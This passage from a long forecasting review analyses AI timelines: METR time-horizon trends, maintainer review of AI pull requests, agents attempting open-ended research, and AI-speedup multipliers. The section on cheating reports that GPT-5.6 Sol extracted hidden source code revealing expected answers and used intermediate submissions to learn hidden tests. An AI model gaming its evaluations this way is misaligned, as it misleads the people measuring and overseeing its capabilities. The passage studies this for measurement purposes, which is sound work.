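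METR's task suite stops giving reliable measurements just as the two formulas' predictions begin to separate. METR reached the suite's 16-hour limit in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. With AI 2027's values, the formulas differ by a factor of only 1.8 after 18 months, which is less than the error in METR's recent estimates. After 24 months they give 80% horizons of about 10 and 38 hours. The 50% horizons would be roughly five times as long, far above the limit.

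### Errors in the human times

Most mistakes in METR's task lengths should have little effect on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

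An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and real growth has been faster than METR's trend. If the lengths of the long tasks are overestimated, real growth has been slower than the trend. METR warns about both possibilities in its January note. Undetected cheating by AI systems could also inflate the latest horizons.

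Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch may also explain some of the fast growth in 2024. Models crossed most of it as their horizon grew from about 4 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) to about 40 minutes (o1, end of 2024).

### Evidence since METR reached its ceiling

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR added far longer tasks than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially while AI systems remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. The constant formula predicts continued exponential growth, but a 10% acceleration would look much the same over a few months.

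OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a success rate of about one in four more than doubled in seven months.

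A rough fit of METR's curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, shows the 50% horizon rising from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% estimates are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But they may help explain why Naam, who uses the 80% horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds very slow growth in the same company's work between June and October, much slower than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

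Progress at Anthropic gives more support to acceleration. METR studied the company's internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) The estimate is based on general test scores, not time horizons. METR also attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Forecasting models already include that help separately, so also using it to justify a higher value of *a* would count it twice.

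### How much the answer moves the date, and how to find it

Changing the growth parameter can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to about 2050, because the task lengths the model requires are many doublings away. If the doublings accelerate, the last ones take almost no time. If they don't, each one needs as much additional progress as the first, and many may fall in years when computing power is growing more slowly.

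Measuring more horizons would answer the question only slowly. Suppose the doubling time is now four months. If it stays constant, the next four doublings take 16 months and the four after that take another 16. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take about 14 months and 9 months. To observe all eight, METR would need to measure horizons reliably from 16 hours up to about 4,100 hours (two work-years), which is already twice the horizon Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs.

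A quicker test would measure how difficulty rises with task length at a single point in time. Researchers could give current AI systems tasks that take experts a day, a week and a month, and apply Nguyen and Fithian's method to the results. If difficulty rose much less from a week to a month than over an equal number of doublings below a day, this would be direct evidence for the argument from shared skills. If difficulty rose by the same amount with each doubling, forecasters would have good reason to assume a constant doubling time up to at least a month.

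The test needs AI systems that sometimes succeed at month-long tasks, and people willing to spend a month on each one. Timing three experts on each of 50 such tasks would take 150 months of skilled work.

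## Does skill at scored tasks carry over to unscored work?

Month-long test projects would be expensive to grade as well as to time. A program can check whether a kernel runs faster, but a person has to read and judge most projects of that length. Most real engineering has no automatic score either, and forecasters disagree about how much harder this makes the work for AI. FutureSearch's estimate of this feedback-loop gap was about three times Lifland's.

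### Why an automatic score helps

An AI system with access to a score can use it to decide which changes to keep, and the agents in the original RE-Bench tests relied on this heavily. At the rates Lifland and Jurkovic report, an agent would check its score 200 to 290 times in eight hours, and a human expert about 27 times.

An invented example shows how much depends on those checks. Suppose an agent tries many small changes to a training program. One in five improves it, and the other four make it worse by the same amount. With a score, the agent keeps the improvements and discards the rest, so it gains 0.2 units per attempt on average. Without one, it has to judge each change for itself. If it judges correctly with probability q, its average gain per attempt is

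0.2q − 0.8(1 − q) = q − 0.8.

An agent whose judgement is right 70% of the time makes the program worse the longer it works. One whose judgement is right 90% of the time gains 0.1, half of what it would gain if its work were scored. Working longer helps a lot on RE-Bench, but on unscored work it helps only if the agent's judgement is good.

Scores also help developers train the system, because a model can practise a scored task thousands of times without anyone reading its attempts. In its January 2026 note on the time horizon, METR points out that anything a program can grade can become a training task. To keep a gradable benchmark from overestimating real ability, designers therefore have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard. So benchmark scores very likely overstate ability on real work. It is less clear by how much, and whether the gap is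 growing.

### Messier tasks that still have a score

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a difference within METR's own suite. They listed 16 features of messy work, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time, and gave each task of a minute or longer one point for each feature it had. With each extra point, AI agents' success rate fell by about 8 percentage points relative to what task length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained.

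METR's tasks averaged 3.2 messiness points, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would get between 9 and 15. If the same relation held at those scores, an agent's success rate on a paper with 12 points would be 71 percentage points lower than on a typical METR task of the same length. An agent that succeeded on 90% of typical tasks would succeed on 19% of such papers. The relation may well not hold so far outside the data, but the calculation shows how little we can infer from METR's suite about very messy work.

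From GPT-4 in early 2023 to the models of early 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite, and the messier half showed no plateau. Jurkovic estimated a lag of 7 to 15 months from the chart of these results.

However, a program scored all of these tasks, even the messiest. Kwa and colleagues list this among the systematic differences between their suite and real work, because automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take and reduces the need for judgement. Their analysis therefore shows how AI handles novelty or scarce resources, but not how it handles work that nobody knows how to write a scoring program for.

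### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded the same work by program and by hand. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects used in METR's first productivity experiment. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts, about the rate expected from its time horizon of roughly an hour.

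The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was good enough to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks. The other 11 had similar faults at similar rates, so the pull requests that got the main function right were not noticeably better in other respects.

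Four cases are too few to estimate well how often a solution that passes the tests is good enough to merge. If half of all such solutions were good enough, the researchers would still have found none in four about one time in 16. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, a forum version of the study, called Claude 3.7 Sonnet an odd choice because it was notorious for ignoring users' intentions and exploiting tests. The commenter wanted the experiment repeated with a model such as GPT-5.

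A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), included GPT-5 along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests that these models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

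Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the solutions than when the tests did. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. This matters for judging how useful AI is to a team of engineers, but it is less reassuring about a system meant to replace the team, which would have to work without feedback such as a maintainer's comments. The human versions of the changes also averaged only about 17 lines, while AI 2027's engineering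 milestone requires changes of more than 20,000 lines.

METR also estimated 50% time horizons from both sets of grades.

| Model | Released | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' judgement | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
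| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

These horizons allow a second estimate of the lag, though they are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the curves beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 8 minutes, based on the maintainers' judgement, falls between the test-based horizons of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 15 and 7 months earlier. That puts the lag at 7 to 15 months, the same as Jurkovic's range. The exact match is a coincidence, but two different sets of tasks and graders both give a lag of around a year for models of that period.

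GPT-5 has the largest ratio in the table, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. So models with similar test results can differ considerably in code quality, and at least one company improved it within months, which suggests that this part of the gap depends partly on what companies train for.

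### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work that no program could grade. The tasks were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character.

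An agent running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It also had GPUs, web access, and $3,000 to spend on model use. The original papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. An author of each original paper, who had already spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

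The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

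The reviewers nevertheless scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses similar to the original researchers' but dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had correctly judged that their papers fell short of the standard.

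Each agent could get feedback on its drafts from an AI reviewer that was given only the paper, and from three outside reviewing tools. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found most serious. But it listed them alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rarely by rethinking the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the one tool that had recommended acceptance.

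This helps explain why criticism isn't a full substitute for a score. An agent can tell from a score whether its last change helped, but after a review it has to decide which of a dozen faults matters most and whether to repair the project or start again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex and found nearly all the same failures, so the result isn't limited to one company's model. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, though such bias is unlikely to explain rejections this clear. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

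The rejections matter less for forecasts of AI coders than they seem to, because a superhuman coder doesn't have to choose which experiments are worth running. An agent could fail to produce publishable research and still do the coder's job, and the study is good evidence that agents can do much of that job without supervision. However, a coder also has to follow instructions, manage its time and computing power, and recognise when a task is unfinished, and the agents did all of these badly. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving scores on well-specified measures.

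### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data on everyday work, though less detail about each task. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of its researchers' sessions with coding agents, and sorted the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

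By October, according to the company's later estimates, agents were succeeding on 35% of tasks in this range. If at least half of those successes still needed an intervention, agents were completing fewer than 18% without help. The result on METR's suite looks much better. GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours there when METR counts cheating as failure. With a typical steepness for the success curve (β = 0.86), it should succeed on tasks of 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of OpenAI's range, with probability

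σ(0.86 × ln(11.3 / 5.7)) ≈ 64%.

Familiarity with the code, rather than the lack of an automatic score, could account for the whole difference between 64% and 35%. METR timed newcomers, who can take five or more times as long as the people who maintain the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their own codebase, a task estimated at 5.7 hours could take a newcomer 28 hours or more. At 28 hours, the same formula gives a success rate of about 31%.

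The estimates could also be too high as a measure of unscored work. OpenAI's classifier needed evidence of how a task ended, and the company excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Clear outcomes are probably more common when a program crashes or a test passes than when someone has to judge a design. The remaining sessions may therefore be easier to check than the average task. Researchers also did most of the planning themselves, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

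Naam found very slow growth in the 80% horizon on OpenAI's work between June and October. That horizon is a sensible standard for work that nobody will check, but the estimate here is shaky. The 50% horizon on the same work appears to have doubled about every five months. Changes in the task mix could also hide some progress. OpenAI reports that researchers now give agents higher-level work and longer tasks. If the tasks within each length range have also become harder, the agents have improved more than their success rates show.

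### When models cheat the score

A model trained to raise a score may learn to exploit the scoring program. This skill has no value in work without an automatic score, so cheating can make a model's scores greatly overstate its ability at the underlying work. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

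The estimated 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of rule changes the estimate by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* finds the lowest value roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

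Suppose a hypothetical model solves 30% of a set of long tasks honestly, cheats on 40% and fails the other 30%. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR discards the attempts with cheating, the rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The model's honest ability could be anywhere between 30% and 70%, because nobody knows how it would have done on the other tasks if it couldn't cheat. Discarding those attempts is only accurate if it would have solved those tasks as often as the rest, and the 50% is too high if it cheats mainly when it's stuck.

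METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing systems and couldn't fully automate AI research. For a forecaster who cares about unscored work, METR's usual rule is the safest of the three, because it gives no credit for exploiting a scoring program that real work doesn't have. But the rule works only if METR detects the cheating. METR also believes that how often a model cheats depends partly on how its instructions are worded.

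Opus 4.8 behaved quite differently in the work without an automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no significant attempts to misrepresent results. The agents also dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. The two models come from different companies, so this doesn't show that the missing score caused the difference.

### A constant lag or a difference in kind

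80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* ranks the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. AI performance on unscored work may trail performance on scored work by a roughly constant delay, because the same skills underlie both. A forecaster could then extend the benchmark trend and add the delay. Alternatively, training on scored tasks may mostly teach skills that only scored tasks reward. Performance on unscored work would then fall further behind as benchmark results improve, and any fixed delay would eventually be too short.

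The evidence on code favours the lag. Performance improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, and Anthropic's models got better at satisfying maintainers within months. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), but it regards this as weak evidence that the gap is widening. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is consistent with no widening. The gap narrowed in one of the three projects.

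Even if the gap clearly widened in percentage points, the lag could still be constant. Suppose success on both kinds of work follows the same S-curve, with the odds of success doubling every six months, and unscored work is always 12 months behind. The odds of success on unscored work are then always a quarter of those on scored work.

| Success on scored work | Success on unscored work | Gap in percentage points |
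|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 14 |
| 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 90% | 69% | 21 |

The gap in points more than doubles and then shrinks while the lag in months stays constant, so the lag is a better guide. Results on OpenAI's real tasks suggest that the lag is growing slowly at most. If horizons double every four months on scored tasks and every five on real work, the lag grows by 0.2 months each month, or about two and a half months a year. Both doubling times are too uncertain to establish that the lag is growing at all.

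The case for a difference in kind is stronger for research judgement. The agents in the shadow evaluations could do the engineering but couldn't tell when a question was answered, even when given detailed criticism. However, the models were all released within a few months of each other, so the result shows a large gap but not how it changes over time. It is as compatible with a long lag as with a difference in kind.

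METR argued in 2025 that the gap between test results and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if AI systems can learn to grade unscored work well enough to train other AI systems. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer found many of the right faults, which is somewhat encouraging. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Researchers could cheaply test whether AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad by giving them an unlabeled mix of agents' papers and strong human papers on the same questions.

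Telling a constant lag from a growing one would require both programs and human reviewers to grade the same tasks for each new generation of models. METR's study of maintainers is already close to this. Its five models span 15 months, and the standard error of a trend is inversely proportional to the time span. Spreading the same amount of reviewing over two years would reduce the standard error from 5.5 to about 3.4 points a year, which would give METR about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 9.6 points a year.

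The tasks would also have to be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores are already high. As scores approach the maximum, the gap closes whatever the cause. Reviewers should regrade some old human and AI work in every round, because maintainers' standards may change as AI writes more of the code. Testers would need to check each attempt for cheating, since a rise in undetected cheating would look like a widening gap.

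The study would be even more useful if it included some vaguely described tasks that take people weeks, because neither METR study tested such work. If the lag on these tasks stayed near a year through several generations of models, forecasters could add a year to the dates predicted by the benchmark trend. If the lag grew by a month every month, AI would be making no progress on unscored work.

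## How much does AI help shorten the remaining path?

In Lifland's April 2025 forecast, AI's help with research roughly halves the time from RE-Bench saturation to a superhuman coder, from 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress to about 22 calendar months.

### From 2024-months to calendar months

Lifland and Jurkovic express AI's help as a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Their median estimate at saturation was about 1.17, with a range of 1.05 to 1.6. They reasoned that agents able to do hours of work might make researchers 50% more productive, but that limited computing power might reduce this to a 15% gain in algorithmic progress. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median estimate was 8.5 (80% interval 2.5 to 40) and Jurkovic's was 5.5 (2 to 20).

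Between those two points, the multiplier grows exponentially as AI crosses the gaps. When AI has crossed a fraction x of the total distance, Lifland's median multiplier is

m(x) = 1.17 × (8.5 / 1.17)^x.

AI's help speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, so the overall pace relative to 2024 is

(m(x) + 1) / 2.

This table follows Lifland's median case.

| Share of the distance crossed | Progress multiplier | Overall pace (2024 = 1) | Calendar months since saturation |
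|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.17 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.92 | 1.46 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 3.15 | 2.08 | 14.7 |
| 75% | 5.18 | 3.09 | 18.9 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 4.75 | 21.7 |

The first quarter of the distance takes eight and a half months and the last quarter takes less than three. Calculus gives a formula for the total. If G is the distance in 2024-months and the multiplier rises from m₀ to m₁, the calendar time is

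2G × [1 − ln((1 + m₁) / (1 + m₀)) / ln(m₁ / m₀)],

which for Lifland is 2 × 42.5 × 0.255 = 21.7 months.

Adding this to his saturation date of early 2027, and subtracting a month for unreleased systems, gives autumn 2028, a little before his published median of December 2028. The difference is probably due to the skew in the gap estimates, which raises the median distance to perhaps 48 months. Those 48 months take 24.5 calendar months, which moves the date to around the start of 2029. For Jurkovic, 32.6 months shrink to 19 calendar months. Adding 19 months to his saturation date of spring 2026 gives late 2027, which also agrees with his published median.

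The result depends much more on the final multiplier than on the starting one. With a final multiplier of 2.5, the low end of Lifland's interval, the 42.5 months take 31 calendar months, and with 40 they take 14. Varying the starting multiplier across its full range changes the total by less than four months. So the estimated date of the superhuman coder depends heavily on a guess about how useful that coder will be, because the formula uses that guess to set how much every earlier system helps.

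AI's help also affects how much progress slows in the model after about 2028. The forecasters halved the contribution of human researchers from then on but weren't sure how this would affect AI's contribution. If AI multiplies what people do, a pace of 3 falls to 1.5. If AI adds to what people do, only the human part shrinks, from 1 to 0.5, and the pace falls to 2.5. The forecasters took the geometric mean, 1.94, which is a cut of about a third. At a pace of 1.17, the same rule cuts progress by almost half. The slowdown therefore cuts progress most in simulations where AI isn't yet much help by 2028, which is one reason the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

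### Work that AI can't speed up

Amdahl's law, which Kwa applied to tasks that AI does almost instantly, is a reason to doubt a multiplier as high as 8.5. In its general form, AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose half of a research project's time is spent coding and half is spent waiting for experiments to finish. Making the coding 30 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.94 times as fast, and waiting then takes up 97% of the project's time.

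Lifland and Jurkovic's reasoning about the first multiplier suggests this limit could be severe. If a 50% gain in researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by only 15%, the formula implies that their productivity limits about 39% of the work. If that share never changed, AI labour could never raise the multiplier above 1.64, and Lifland's gaps would take about 36 months to cross instead of 22.

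Extra labour can partly make up for limited computing power, although Amdahl's law assumes it can't. A laboratory with plenty of AI engineers could check code more carefully before running it, use smaller experiments and stop failing ones sooner. The Cobb-Douglas formula from Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code allows for this. With the same starting figures, its exponent for research labour is about 0.34. The superhuman coder provides 900 times as much coding labour, and 900^0.34 is about 10. That is close to Lifland's 8.5, although the calculation treats coding as all of a researcher's work.

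The same starting figures give a multiplier of 1.6 or 10, depending on whether labour can replace computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to measure this from the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories give research teams random amounts of each and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

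### What the formula implies about the past

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal tested the formula by running it backwards. The equation should also describe progress before the simulation's 2025 start, since nothing about that year is special. Using Jurkovic's values, titotal found that the overall pace in 2022 would have been only about 0.6 of the 2024 rate, and calculated that progress in 2025 would then have been about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

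titotal calculated that the superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be 1.17, hardly any speed-up, for the formula to give a multiplier of 1.1 in 2025 and 1 in 2022. Lifland and Kokotajlo said in June 2025 that they hadn't looked closely at this part of the critique, and that it mostly concerned a version of the model that Lifland had since revised.

The objection is correct. Going back in time, the formula's multiplier falls towards zero, as if the lack of AI tools had slowed research down. It should never fall below 1. However, a small change fixes this without giving up the 8.5. Suppose that the multiplier minus one grows exponentially, as in Kwa's uplift model:

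m(x) = 1 + 0.17 × (7.5 / 0.17)^x.

This version still runs from 1.17 to 8.5, but it approaches 1 going back in time and is lower in the middle of the path (2.1 instead of 3.2 at the halfway point). Crossing the gaps then takes 26 months, about four more than before. So the backcast shows that the forecasters chose a poor curve, but it gives little reason to think AI's help will stay small.

### Diminishing returns

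The April 2025 model also assumed that algorithms don't get harder to improve as they get better. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the output of a laboratory's researchers, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls it a mistake they have since fixed.

An example shows the size of the mistake. Suppose research effort triples every year, and this is just enough to make algorithms three times as efficient every year. AI then doubles research effort permanently, on top of its usual growth. Algorithms improve faster at first, but the easiest improvements run out sooner, and growth drifts back to threefold a year. In the long run, algorithms are twice as efficient as they would have been without AI. At threefold growth a year, that is a lead of

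ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years,

or less than eight months. The April model would instead have gained an extra year of algorithmic progress every year.

Even with diminishing returns, AI can speed up progress for longer if its contribution keeps growing, and Lifland's multiplier grows more than sevenfold on the way to the superhuman coder. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the value of AI's help without eliminating it. When Lifland added diminishing returns in May 2025, they delayed his median forecast by 13 months in the simpler time-horizon model and by eight months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

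### The December 2025 revision

With Lifland's median values, the AI Futures Project's new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The older time-horizon model predicted January 2027, about five years earlier, if doublings speed up, and September 2028 if they don't.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less effect from AI's help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
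| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Diminishing returns account for part of the second row. The rest arises because the old model filled in much higher multipliers than the new model does for the period between the present and the superhuman coder. About half of that difference is due to a bug, and half is because the forecasters chose an optimistic method.

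New data contributed little to the delay. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier values predicted, which added 0.6 years. Most of the rest came from correcting or rethinking the model. These changes are some reason to trust the new version more, but they also show that a forecast can be wrong by years because of assumptions its makers didn't know they had made. Lifland's model puts the automated coder in late 2030, but he set his own median later, at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

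The table doesn't apply directly to the benchmarks-and-gaps method, because the project compared the new model only with the simpler of its two old methods. But both old methods relied on AI's help in much the same way. If the 42.5 months had shrunk to 30 instead of 22, the benchmarks-and-gaps date would have moved from late 2028 to mid-2029.

### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

A more capable AI system can help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to a still more capable system. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires that

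r × e × c > 1.

The three factors describe one trip around the loop:

- r is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.
- c is the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

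Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at about 6.5 from the relation between models' scores and training compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if e exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%.

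If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points. To triple efficiency again the next year, the laboratory needs three times the research effort. With no new researchers or chips, AI has to provide the whole increase. At the threshold rate, a 7.1-point rise in the index is exactly enough to triple research effort.

To estimate the present value of e, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. At that rate, 7.1 points would multiply research effort by only about 1.85, when it needs to triple.

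Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of about 0.56, where 1 would be self-sustaining. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, so the true strength is probably lower. If uplift were 2.5, close to Kwa's estimate for total research output, the strength would be 0.37.

Other uncertainties could put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. With tenfold progress and the same survey data, r rises to 2.1 and the strength to about 1.2. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r again.

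An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether e has increased recently. In the two surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. Those figures would put the loop above the threshold for that period if the index rose by fewer than about 7.6 points between the models the staff were using. The index was rising by roughly one point a month, so the result is close to the threshold, and the surveys are too hard to compare to show whether the loop has crossed it.

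The conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore reasonable but weak. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists who wrote the paper called its calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial and lasting acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still shorten the path to an automated coder. Suppose its strength stays at 0.56. Any extra gain in algorithms then leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

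1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

times the original gain. These later gains take time to arrive, so a forecast that covers only a few years would include just some of them. But forecasters don't need self-sustaining acceleration to justify a shorter path, because researchers and chips are still increasing.

### A single multiplier for every gap

The April 2025 model uses the same rule to shorten every gap, so a 2024-month spent learning to work without tests is sped up as much as one spent learning to handle large codebases. Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. AI probably helps most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a trained model run more cheaply, and least with hard-to-check ones, such as designing a new kind of model.

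AI's help could produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI helps to improve only one. Even if that step's compute falls to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and progress then slows until AI can also improve the other step. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

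Better algorithms may also improve narrow skills, such as optimising code against a score, more than the broad skills that messy work requires. Narrow skills could then keep accelerating, because they are the ones used to improve the algorithms. Laboratories might cross the engineering gap quickly but take almost as long as before to cross the feedback gap, which Lifland estimates at six months and FutureSearch at 18. The feedback gap would then make up a much larger share of the remaining time. However, a narrow system might discover a training method that also improves broad skills, and so shorten the feedback gap too.

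### How fast progress has become

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project were much less confident of a large speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 that asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In Lifland's April median case, overall progress reaches three times its 2024 pace in the second half of 2028.

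METR estimated in October 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled in a year, with AI responsible for about 80% of the increase. This suggests that those probabilities may have been too low. If AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, the corresponding multiplier in Lifland's model is 2.6, which the model reaches 40% of the way to the superhuman coder. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to 12% to 64% of the way.

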